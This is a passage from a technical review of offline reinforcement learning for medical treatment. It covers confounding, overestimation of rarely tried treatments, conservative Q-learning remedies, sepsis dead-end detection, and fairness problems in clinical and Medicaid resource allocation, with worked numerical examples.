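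Even if the gain of 0.0101 is real, it amounts to about 6% of one point of disability. Physicians at these hospitals followed the guidelines closely, which left little to improve. The problem was also barely sequential, since 98.3% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so the result provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust hour by hour.

Rhee is the paper's only author and works at a company, JLK Inc. All the data come from one registry that other researchers can obtain only with permission. Rhee calculated the p-values almost as if 15 overlapping analyses of the same patients were separate experiments, so the false gain was less certain than the p-value of 0.0002 suggests. These limitations are not reasons to believe the original improvement, because two analyses without reinforcement learning also pointed to little or no benefit, and Rhee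 had no evident reason to prefer a null result. The six-step checklist that Rhee proposes for other studies has weaker support, because it came from this one dataset and nobody has yet tested it on another.

### Errors that a better estimator can repair

A better estimator can help when the records contain the needed information but the analysis wasted or distorted it. Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust methods can reduce the noise of importance sampling, and a model that adjusts properly for recorded severity can remove the bias that Rhee found. Researchers can also use the original entries to correct timing errors if the hospital stored the time of each reading and dose. If staff wrote up several hours of care at the end of a shift, the true order of events may be lost.

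If clinicians never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, an estimator can only guess its effect on them by extrapolating from other patients. This extrapolation led some learned policies to recommend almost no treatment for the sickest patients. An algorithm that stays close to recorded practice avoids the worst of these guesses, but it cannot discover whether an untried treatment would have been better.

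Unrecorded severity is beyond repair for a similar reason. The figures of 29% and 16% are compatible with a drug that saves lives and with one that kills, and a million more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. What an analyst can do is admit the uncertainty. In the example, the hidden factor is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and raises the risk of death up to sevenfold. A standard formula says that such a factor can inflate the ratio between two death rates by at most:

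(4 × 7) / (4 + 7 − 1) = 2.8

The observed ratio is 29/16, or 1.81, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.65, which would mean the drug prevents a third of deaths. A safety test that allowed for this much hidden bias would return NSF instead of approving the harmful policy. But the user has to choose the 4 and the 7 by medical judgement, since they can't be estimated from the records, and the test still wouldn't show that the drug works.

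Finding that out requires different data. Hospitals could record the missing facts, such as how ill the doctor thought the patient looked. Where doctors are undecided between two treatments, hospitals could also assign one at random and record the probabilities. Good evidence of this kind requires many records. With Hoeffding's bound, about 1,420 confounded records are enough for the harmful policy of withholding the drug to pass in the typical case. Approving the beneficial policy of giving the drug to everyone would take about 9,600 records if a coin toss had assigned it.

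## Keeping a learned policy close to what the data support

Some of the sepsis policies recommended almost no treatment for the sickest patients, although clinicians had rarely tried it. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, is prone to this mistake when it learns from fixed records. It estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s. For each recorded decision, it moves the estimate towards a target:

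target = reward + γ × (highest estimated Q in the next state)

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the noisiest estimates belong to the actions with the fewest records.

### Why rare treatments look best

Suppose patients in one state can receive one of three treatments. Survival earns 10 points and death earns none, so a treatment's true value is 10 times the probability that a patient survives with it.

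| Treatment | Patients in the records | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Y | 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Z | 3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

All three patients on Z survived, which had a 34% chance. Q-learning therefore gives everyone Z, the worst treatment, and values the state at 10. If one of the three had died, Z would have scored 6.7 and the algorithm would have correctly chosen X. Over many possible datasets, the state's estimated value averages about 8.7 instead of 8, even though the estimate for each treatment is right on average.

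The error then spreads to earlier decisions, because the false 10 raises the estimated value of any treatment that tends to bring patients into this state. If each of 750 states had a treatment like Z, about 257 states would look this good by chance, and the policy would steer patients towards them.

A neural network gives a value even to a treatment that no patient received, by extrapolating from other cases. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. In one experiment, they trained two copies of an algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. The copy that only learned from the records did much worse in every trial than the copy that controlled the robot. Expert data didn't help, because the learner soon preferred actions the expert had not taken. A learner that can act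 will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't correct its estimates this way.

### Three remedies

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* removes actions that clinicians seldom took. In the version for a fixed list of actions, which Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) presented in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the policy may use an action only if:

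(probability of the action in the records) / (probability of the most common action) > τ

Here Y's ratio is 0.5 and Z's is 0.0015, so a threshold τ of 0.3 keeps X and Y and removes Z. The algorithm applies the same rule when it computes its targets, which stops Z's false value from spreading. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

The ratio measures how popular a treatment is, which is only a rough guide to how much evidence supports an estimate of its effects. A treatment that 1,000 out of 100,000 patients received would usually fail, while one that two out of five received could pass. SPIBB avoids this problem by counting records. Fujimoto and Conti's group tested algorithms on Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained player, and most did worse than that player. The batch-constrained version matched or beat the player,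 but the group liken it to a robust form of imitation.

*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every action available but lowers the values of those the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual error:

loss = α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ × (Q − target)²

The sum runs over all the actions in a state, and its logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest Q, so the penalty is large when some action looks much better than the ones clinicians chose. With α at 1, and a separate value for each treatment instead of a neural network, minimising this loss leaves X at 8.0, moves Y to 7.4 and cuts Z from 10 to 3.6, well below its true value of 7. If Z really did save everyone, the estimate from the same three records would still be 3.6.

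Levine and colleagues note that a simpler penalty, which lowers values without the second term in the brackets, is too pessimistic. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on one set of robot data, the estimate of the policy's value was 151 points too low with the simpler penalty and 43 points too low with the full one. Taking the lower of two estimates, a common safeguard, gave a value 3.7 million points too high. Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α makes the estimate a lower bound in simpler settings, but left a rigorous analysis of deep neural networks for later work.

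*Implicit Q-learning* never evaluates an action missing from the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the highest Q in the target with an *expectile* of the recorded actions' values, an average that gives more weight to high values as its level rises. At level 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and it approaches the maximum as the level approaches 1. The example state is worth 7.98 at level 0.9, because three patients out of 3,003 hardly affect the expectile, and 8.9 at level 0.999.

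Taking an expectile over individual patients' outcomes would make a treatment look good when a patient was merely lucky. The algorithm therefore averages the outcomes of each treatment first and applies the expectile only across treatments. Averaging helps when a treatment has many records, but the average for Z is still 10.

The final policy imitates the recorded decisions, giving each a weight of exp(β × (Q − state value)). The table compares the methods on the example:

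| Method | Value of Z | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10.0 | Everyone gets Z |
| Batch-constrained, τ = 0.3 | Not considered | Everyone gets X |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 3.6 | Everyone gets X |
| Implicit, level 0.9, β = 1 | 10.0 | 76% get X, 23% Y and 1% Z |
| Implicit, level 0.9, β = 5 | 10.0 | 3% get X and 97% Z |

The last row assumes nobody caps the weights. Avoiding unseen actions gives little protection against rarely seen ones if β is too high. Each method has a setting like this, and hospitals cannot tune it by trying the policies on patients.

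### Medical dead-ends

Algorithms can also use sparse records to warn against treatments, which is easier than finding the best one. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever clinicians do next. They estimate two values for each treatment. The first, Q_D, comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If Q_D is −0.8, the patient has an 80% chance of dying even with the best possible treatment afterwards. The second, Q_R, comes from a reward of 1 for recovery and serves as a check on the first.

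A policy is "secure" if it satisfies:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A secure policy can choose a treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 at most 20% of the time. This limit is weak, because the policy can still choose a treatment with a 30% risk of death 70% of the time, even when another treatment carries only a 10% risk.

The researchers trained the method on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They red-flagged a state when the median treatment had a Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a Q_R of 0.75 or lower. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated 25% risk of death, far below the certain death that defines a dead-end. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

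Earlier warnings were less reliable than their low false positive rate suggests. Fatemi and colleagues report that the method flagged a dead-end up to 48 hours before death in 2.7% of the patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates apply to the whole test group, it flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. A doctor who took such a flag literally might give up on a patient who could recover. The researchers warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

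They also estimate that more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death were harmful. This claim is harder to test than the warnings, because doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively. The records also count a patient as dying when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment, so the algorithm may partly be predicting those decisions. They used no conservative learning method and no data from a second hospital.

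*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) added the conservative penalty and replaced the expected return with the average of the worst outcomes. This method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. But the average of the worst outcomes is never higher than the average of all outcomes, so earlier warnings are expected at the same threshold. A score of −1 also no longer means that death is certain. If the only outcomes are death and survival, and the score averages the worst 10% of outcomes, it reaches −1 once the risk of death reaches 10%.

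### Offering several treatments

A policy can leave the final choice to the clinician. In 2020, Shengpu Tang and colleagues proposed *set-valued policies*, which recommend every action whose estimated value is close to the best. If "close" means within 10%, the conservative values above would put X (8.0) and Y (7.4) in the set. The clinician could choose between them using facts missing from the chart, such as the patient's wishes. The ordinary Q-learning values would put only Z in the set, so the values need to be trustworthy before they are used this way.

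Small losses can compound over a long stay. If a clinician picks an action 5% worse than the best at each of ten decisions, and the losses multiply, the final result is about 40% worse. The algorithm has to account for this when limiting the size of each set.

It is also uncertain whether longer lists help clinicians. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians made decisions on six written cases, with AI information in three designs. Their decisions moved towards the advice, but the quality of the decisions did not change significantly. The physicians improved on poor advice more easily when it was given directly and with fewer options.

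### Ruling treatments out

Some actions are dangerous enough to forbid outright. For example, a hospital might never want a policy to recommend insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The programmer can remove that action from the policy's options in those states, so that no reward can lead the policy to choose it. Zhao sees a weakness in using large negative rewards instead, because other rewards can outweigh them. Unlike the statistical methods, a hard exclusion doesn't require records of the harm it prevents.

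The rule that excludes certain actions should apply during learning as well as when the policy is used to treat patients. Suppose a state is valued at 9 because of a forbidden dose, but its best permitted action is worth 5. A policy learned without the rule will send patients to that state instead of one worth 7, and when the rule then blocks the dose, they will be left with 5.

Exclusions cover only dangers that someone has anticipated and that the chart records. A rule based on the current glucose reading, for example, would miss insulin still active from earlier doses. Doctors may also disagree about what to forbid. A ban on vasopressors at normal blood pressure would have answered one objection to the AI Clinician, but the system's designers thought that earlier treatment might help.

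### Limiting which states the policy reaches

Conservative Q-learning discourages unusual actions, but a series of ordinary actions can still lead a patient into a state that the records hardly cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "guardian", a classifier that checks whether a combination of state and action resembles those in the records. The algorithm learns a model of how patients respond and searches for the policy with the highest return in that model, subject to a cap on how often the policy produces combinations unlike those in the records. It also limits how far patients' oxygen saturation falls below 92% and their urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

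They tested several versions on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 91% | 5.53% |
| Model-based, guardian only | 57% | 2.32% |
| Model-based, guardian and clinical limits | 55% | 1.38% |
| Model-based, clinical limits only | Almost 0% | No estimate |

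The last row is the best evidence for the guardian, because without the guardian the algorithm exploited errors in its model and chose treatments that clinicians almost never gave. The clinical limits also seem useful, since the full method left fewer states below both thresholds than standard care did.

The mortality estimates are much less convincing. A fall from 6.32% to 1.38% would mean that better doses of fluids and vasopressors could prevent 78% of deaths. Nobody has treated patients with these policies, and the policy with the largest estimated gain disagrees with clinicians almost half the time. The policy with 91% agreement has a more believable estimated gain of 0.8 percentage points.

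Unlike the three general remedies, this method guarantees its clinical limits with a stated probability. That probability is at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, where β is the accepted risk of leaving the familiar region and δ covers errors from limited data. With both at 0.05, it is only 70%. The proof also needs far more data than the study had. For a patient state with 13 measurements and an action with two doses, one error term is √(ln(1/δ) / (N h²⁸)), where N is the number of records and h sets how widely the model smooths over similar patients. With h at 0.5 and the same δ, N has to reach about 800 million before this term falls below 1. The study had at most about 340,000 four-hour records, so its evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

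### When the records teach the wrong lesson

A policy can stay close to clinicians' decisions without capturing the reasons behind them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) audited two sepsis models by changing one part of a patient's record and checking how the recommended treatment changed. The first was a sequence model trained to imitate clinicians' next doses, given the patient's past measurements and treatments. The second left out past treatments, gave rare decisions more weight and used the conservative penalty.

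The sequence model looked better on standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other model, and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher.

The main audit tested how the models responded to lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Guidelines call for stronger treatment as lactate rises. Ren and Liao set lactate to 15 different levels throughout each patient's recent history and kept everything else the same. As lactate rose, the second model increased treatment by about 10%. The sequence model cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the cut at extreme levels.

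They describe this as a reduction in vasopressors, although the measure combined vasopressors and fluids. In a separate test of vasopressors alone, using records from MIMIC-IV, the sequence model recommended *less* vasopressor when falling blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when blood pressure fell alone.

Ren and Liao think this happens because doctors often withdraw vasopressors from dying patients when the aim of care changes from survival to comfort. The records don't label those decisions, so a model can learn that very sick patients need less treatment. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing such patients from the data. The lactate result also comes from a single training run, and changing lactate alone creates some combinations of values that real patients could hardly have.

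The audit shows that a policy can imitate the data closely and have a good estimated value, yet still respond dangerously. It doesn't show that conservative Q-learning solves this problem, because the two models differed in several ways and the sequence model had no value penalty. Hiding past treatments may have made most of the difference. Ren and Liao treat the audit as a screen that a policy must pass before a clinical study, since following guidelines does not prove that patients will do better.

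The three general remedies can also give wrong answers when data are plentiful. In the earlier sepsis example, the drug saved lives, but hidden severity made it appear to raise mortality. Giving it and withholding it were equally common, so batch-constrained Q-learning would allow both. The conservative penalty would bring their values closer together but still rank withholding the drug higher, and implicit Q-learning would also favour withholding it. Pessimism limits guesses about what the records don't contain, but it has no effect on confounding in the records themselves, as Zhao points out for conservative and implicit Q-learning.

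These remedies also don't limit any particular harm. The δ in Kumar and colleagues' proofs concerns the policy's average return, so it doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out. A hospital that wants to limit kidney damage, for example, would still have to run a separate safety test on the learned policy. Keeping the policy close to existing practice makes that test easier, because more of the recorded patients received what the policy recommends.

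### How far to move from present practice

In the three-treatment example, clinicians' current mix of X, Y and Z gives a survival rate of 78.3%. A policy limited to X and Y can raise this to 80% by giving everyone X. A policy based on the three lucky patients gives everyone Z and lowers it to 70%. Excluding Z loses nothing here because Z is worse than X, but if Z's true survival rate were 95%, excluding it would keep survival 15 percentage points below the best achievable rate.

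A policy that stays close to the records can improve on clinicians only where they already treat similar patients differently. If they all treat similar patients the same way, a cautious algorithm can only copy them, including any mistake they share. Where they differ, they may have unrecorded reasons, so confounding may distort the estimated gains. A modest estimated gain from choosing between two common treatments is therefore more believable than a large one from a rare treatment, but either could be wrong.

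More records of the same practice would add little information about Z. Clinicians give it to one patient in 1,000, so finding another 300 patients on Z would take about 300,000 new records. If clinicians had a good medical reason to think Z might help, they could find out with a randomised trial of a few hundred patients in each group.

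## Fairness between patient groups when the data are historical

Clinicians may often give a good treatment to one group of patients and rarely give it to another. An algorithm trained on their records can learn that difference. Inequity can also come from unequal access to care, errors in measuring illness, and the outcome the designer chooses to reward.

### When cost stands in for need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen outcome involves prediction, not reinforcement learning. US health systems use commercial software to pick patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used product understated how ill Black patients were. They compared its scores with the health records of 43,539 white and 6,079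 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing this difference in illness would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted medical costs, and at any given score the two groups' later costs were about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors, changing only the outcome:

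| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to test an algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the prediction target in this way reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

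A reward based on cost would repeat the mistake. Suppose a follow-up call would prevent the same illness in either of two patients, saving $5,000 for the first but $3,200 for the second, who would have had trouble getting treatment. If only one can be called, a policy that minimises cost calls the first. The policy could also harm patients by reducing their care, which a prediction can't do by itself. If fewer specialist referrals mean a lower bill, the policy earns more reward by referring fewer patients.

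A fairness constraint measured in the same dollars wouldn't detect this problem. Zhao adds that it can grow over time, since a group that receives fewer resources shows less benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even fewer.

### Faulty measurements and unequal treatment

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it misses low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The sepsis method with a "guardian", described earlier, limits how far oxygen saturation falls below 92%. If the readings come from a pulse oximeter, a policy could satisfy that limit in the records while Black patients more often had low oxygen that went undetected.

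Severity scores can have similar faults. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) tests fair imitation of sepsis clinicians on MIMIC-III records, to keep prejudice out of the learned policy. Its measure of treatment outcome penalises high scores on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, and any rise in SOFA or lactate since the previous time step. But an academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* wrote that several studies had found SOFA to mispredict deaths in a way likely to divert resources from Black patients. One survey response is weak evidence, but a hospital can easily check whether patients with the same score die at the same rate in each group before using the score in a reward.

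Past treatment is harder to check. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, cite evidence that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation. To look for such differences in sepsis care, they propose training an algorithm to imitate how one group was treated, such as men, and then applying it to another, such as women. They measure differential care by the gap between the treatment the algorithm predicts for a woman and the treatment she received. They designed the method for data on 9,306 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals.

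A difference in treatment between patient groups could come from prejudice or from something about the patients that the chart omits. We also can't tell from the difference alone which group was treated better. If doctors overuse ventilation in men, a policy that ventilates women as often as men would make women's care worse.

### What a small group's records can show

Suppose 10% of patients suffer some harm under a policy, and a hospital wants to know whether the rate is the same in two groups. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

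margin = 1.96 × √( 0.1 × 0.9 / n₁ + 0.1 × 0.9 / n₂ )

| Patients in larger group | Patients in smaller group | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10.9 |

The second row shows that extra records from the majority don't help. The last row repeats the first after off-policy evaluation has cut each group's effective sample size to a tenth. The sepsis study that compared time blocks had an effective sample size of slightly more than a tenth of its test data when it used eight-hour blocks. The stroke study kept only 0.2%, which would leave a group of 300 with an effective sample size of less than one patient.

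With a margin of error of 11 points, an estimated gap of zero is weak evidence that the groups have equal harm rates. If the smaller group's true harm rate were 20%, twice the majority's, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing three or fewer harms among its 30 patients and concluding that its rate was no higher. An auditor who reports only statistically significant gaps will rarely report one for a small group. A Seldonian test instead requires evidence that the gap is within the permitted limit. If that limit were 5 points, the test would return NSF here, because the data are consistent with a larger gap.

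Data from large groups can be uninformative too, if nearly everyone in them received the same treatment. In Rhee's stroke registry, doctors prescribed statins to between 87% and 92% of patients in every combination of sex and age group. Only 22% of patients had an estimated chance of a prescription between 10% and 90%, so the registry provided little basis for comparing the drug's effect between groups.

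Broad categories can also hide differences between smaller groups. If four groups are equal in size, and the harm rate is 14% among Black women and white men but 6% among Black men and white women, the rate is exactly 10% for women, men, Black patients and white patients. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman and Hashem, 2026) found that summaries by a single characteristic concealed different error patterns in models that predict intensive care deaths in MIMIC-IV, even within some of the larger combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Whether an attempt to make the models fairer seemed to work also depended on the measure used. Checking more combinations finds more of these problems, but each combination has fewer patients and therefore a wider margin of error.

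### How caution can preserve under-treatment

The methods in the previous section avoid treatments with few records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) argues that this pessimism is especially important in healthcare, where a treatment may look effective in limited data but be unproven or unsafe. Drug Z in the earlier example, which looked effective by chance, is such a case. But the same caution can disadvantage a group that clinicians have under-treated.

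Suppose a treatment raises survival from 70% to 80% in both groups, and the records happen to show this correctly. Clinicians gave it to half of the 4,000 patients in group A but to only 10 of the 400 in group B. A cautious algorithm compares the options by a lower 95% confidence bound, which is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors:

| Group | Option | Patients | Survival in the records | Lower bound |
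|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treat | 2,000 | 80% | 78.5% |
| A | Don't treat | 2,000 | 70% | 68.3% |
| B | Treat | 10 | 80% | 59.2% |
| B | Don't treat | 390 | 70% | 66.2% |

The resulting policy treats everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Survival rises from 75% to 80% in A and falls from 70.3% to 70% in B, so the gap grows from 4.7 to 10 percentage points. The mistake also becomes permanent, because there will be no further records of group B patients receiving the treatment.

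*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the guarantee behind such methods, which is that a pessimistic algorithm can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well. Those policies include treating everyone in group A but not everyone in group B, so the guarantee can hold for both groups and still leave B with worse care.

In this example, 23 treated patients in group B instead of 10 would have been enough to change the decision, so a small trial could correct it. The analyst could also pool the groups, and everyone would then get the treatment. That is right if the treatment works equally well in both groups, but possibly dangerous if it doesn't. A compromise is to use group A's results in the estimate for group B, and give them less weight as B's own records accumulate. Clinicians have to judge how similar the groups are likely to be, because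 ten patients are too few to show it.

### Safety thresholds in Medicaid care management

Two papers from 2025 apply offline reinforcement learning to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Both use data from Waymark, a company that contacts Medicaid members and coordinates their care. All seven researchers on each paper list Waymark as an affiliation. The policies recommend one of nine kinds of action, such as a phone call, a home visit or help with benefits.

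*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents HACO, a method that first estimates the risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission soon after each decision. It then sets a risk threshold that about 90% of decisions should fall below, and learns only from those decisions. In records of 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients, an emergency visit or admission followed 1.82% of all decisions and 1.15% of those below the threshold.

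The 37% reduction in harm that the paper reports comes from leaving the riskiest 12% of decisions out of the comparison, not from making any patient safer. The harm rate for those decisions works out at about 6.7%. The risk model uses only the patient's state, so it assigns the same risk to dangerous and safe actions in that state. The exclusion mainly removes the members most likely to end up in hospital, who are the people an outreach programme most needs data on.

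HACO applies the same threshold to everyone and audits the groups afterwards. The average return was −0.150 for Black members, −0.177 for white members and −0.206 for Hispanic members, where a value closer to zero means fewer recorded emergencies. These returns describe past care, not the new policy. The higher return for Black members may reflect better health, but people who can't easily reach a hospital also have fewer recorded visits. In Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison, the cost of emergency and hospital care was a better guide to Black patients' needs than total cost, but worse than a count of their illnesses. The racial audit is also weak because its largest category is "Other".

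The second method, FG-FARL, does set a separate threshold for each group. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One counts the same share of each group's states as safe. The other maximizes the number of states that count as safe while keeping each group's harm rate under a cap.

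The first version produced nearly equal shares across racial groups, from 87.5% to 88.1%. This follows almost automatically from setting each group's threshold at its own 90th percentile, and it doesn't mean the groups would receive equal amounts of outreach. The second version capped harm at 2 percentage points above the rate under a single threshold, or about 3%. Harm was below 2% even with almost nothing screened out, so the cap had little effect, and over 99% of states counted as safe in every group. Groups with fewer than 200 calibration records get the common threshold instead of their own, which avoids unstable estimates but leaves the smallest groups without the method's protection.

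The estimated value of the FG-FARL policy was −0.165941, the same as HACO's and almost identical to the −0.165938 for imitating past decisions. The paper attributes the similarity to rare harms and a deliberately simple evaluation model, and warns against concluding much from it. A more flexible evaluation of conservative Q-learning gave values from −4.3 to +4.2, although true values cannot be above zero because the reward is never positive. The two studies offer a practical way to audit groups, but little evidence that either method would make care safer or fairer.

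### Reminders that helped women more

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* gives a clearer example of a gap that optimisation widened. Its data were 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect prescriptions, and the policy chose among 12 sending times. These are the estimated response rates:

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
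| Highest average response | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Highest average response with a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Plain optimisation helped both sexes, but women more than men. Adding the limit raised men's response by another 2 points and lowered women's by 1. If the groups are similar in size, the average response rose slightly, which suggests that plain optimisation had not found the best policy.

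The algorithm enforces the limit by giving more weight to rewards in the group that is doing worse and less to rewards in the better-off group. If the adjustment becomes too large, the better-off group's weight turns negative and the algorithm starts optimizing for worse results in that group. The paper warns that this may be undesirable, and a designer can prevent it by capping the adjustment.

In the paper's tests on public datasets, this method usually earned more reward than RobinHood, which requires high confidence that a policy is fair. On a drug-use dataset with a permitted gap of 0.03, its reward was 0.52, compared with 0.14 for RobinHood. But the method has no final safety test, and in another version of the drug-use experiment its average gap was 0.058, almost twice the limit.

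The reminder results are off-policy estimates. Past messages went out as soon as each medicine was ready, and the researchers treated those times as random. A pharmacy may prepare some drugs or serve some neighbourhoods at particular hours, which would confound the comparison. The paper describes the recorded response as a click in one place and a collected prescription in another, and neither shows that the patient took the medicine.

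### Sharing out a limited number of calls

Reminders can go to everyone, but nurses can call only a few people each week. Researchers often model this kind of rationing as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, in which each person is an "arm" whose condition can change whether or not anyone calls. The usual method ranks people by their *Whittle index*, the bonus for not calling someone that would make not calling as good as calling. People who need a call and respond well have a high index, while those who respond slightly less well may never get a call.

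Armman, a charity in India, sends weekly voice messages about health to thousands of women during and after pregnancy, and has a few dozen staff to call those who stop listening. The system that chooses whom to call earned a reward of 1 for each woman who listened that week. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, learned from Armman's staff that this reward gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications. Low-risk mothers often had other support, so it mattered less whether they listened.

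Choosing better rewards by hand proved difficult and could make the allocation even less fair. In Jain and colleagues' method, the health experts instead give a general instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers. The algorithm edits past call records to match the instruction, then searches for rewards that would have produced the edited records. On data from a 2021 deployment, the new allocations matched the experts' goals better. The method corrects a fault in the reward that would not have been revealed by any constraint on listening rates, but the experiment doesn't show that mothers' health improved.

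Other researchers change the allocation rule. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) adds constraints so that different people and communities are fairly represented among those contacted. Their *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) forbids the algorithm to favour a person over someone with a higher long-term value. This resembles Jabbari and colleagues' rule for actions and has the same weakness, since it offers little to people who benefit less from a call.

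Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, focus on groups' results instead, testing the max-min and Nash welfare objectives in simulations. In a diabetes programme with six groups defined by age and sex, the max-min rule made results about 1.5 times as even with almost no loss of blood sugar control. In another test it wasted resources on two groups that barely responded. Nash welfare handled those groups better but gave too much to a group with 5 of the 100 people, until the researchers corrected for group size. All these results assume that the planner knows how each person responds, which is the hardest thing to learn about a small group.

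### Four ideas of a fair share

A hypothetical clinic has 60 calls to divide between two groups of 100 patients each. Without calls, 40 patients in group A and 60 in group B take their medicine. Every ten calls lead two more patients to take it if made to group A, or four more if made to group B.

| Aim | Calls to A | Calls to B | A taking medicine | B taking medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
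| Largest total | 0 | 60 | 40 | 84 | 124 |
| Equal treatment | 30 | 30 | 46 | 72 | 118 |
| Equal benefit | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 | 116 |
| Priority to the worst off | 60 | 0 | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Equal outcome | 60 | 0 | 52 | 52 | 104 |

Equal treatment is the easiest to carry out, because the clinic doesn't need to know how well calls work. It tends to leave most of the original gap in place, and here it widens the gap from 20 points to 26. Equal benefit keeps the gap at 20 points, but depends on estimates of each group's response that may be little better than guesses. Priority to the worst off narrows the gap to 8 points, but its total is 12 patients below the largest total. Calls alone can't produce equal outcomes, so the clinic would also have to withdraw support from eight patients in group B, which would help nobody.

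Giving priority to group A seems the most defensible choice if its members are worse off and a missed dose harms them as much as it harms group B. Someone who disagrees can point to the 24 patients in group B who would have taken their medicine, and ask why 12 in group A should outweigh them. How much extra weight to give a worse-off person's gain is a moral question, which the clinic can't answer from the records. If the clinic has no reliable estimates of need or response, equal treatment is a reasonable fallback.

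The conflict depends on calls working half as well in group A. If callers who spoke group A's language raised its response to four patients per ten calls, 124 patients in total would take their medicine however the calls were divided. The clinic could then send 55 calls to A and 5 to B, and 62 patients in each group would take their medicine. A policy trained on the old records would allocate calls as if the poor response were a fixed trait of group A.

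### Should a policy see race or sex?

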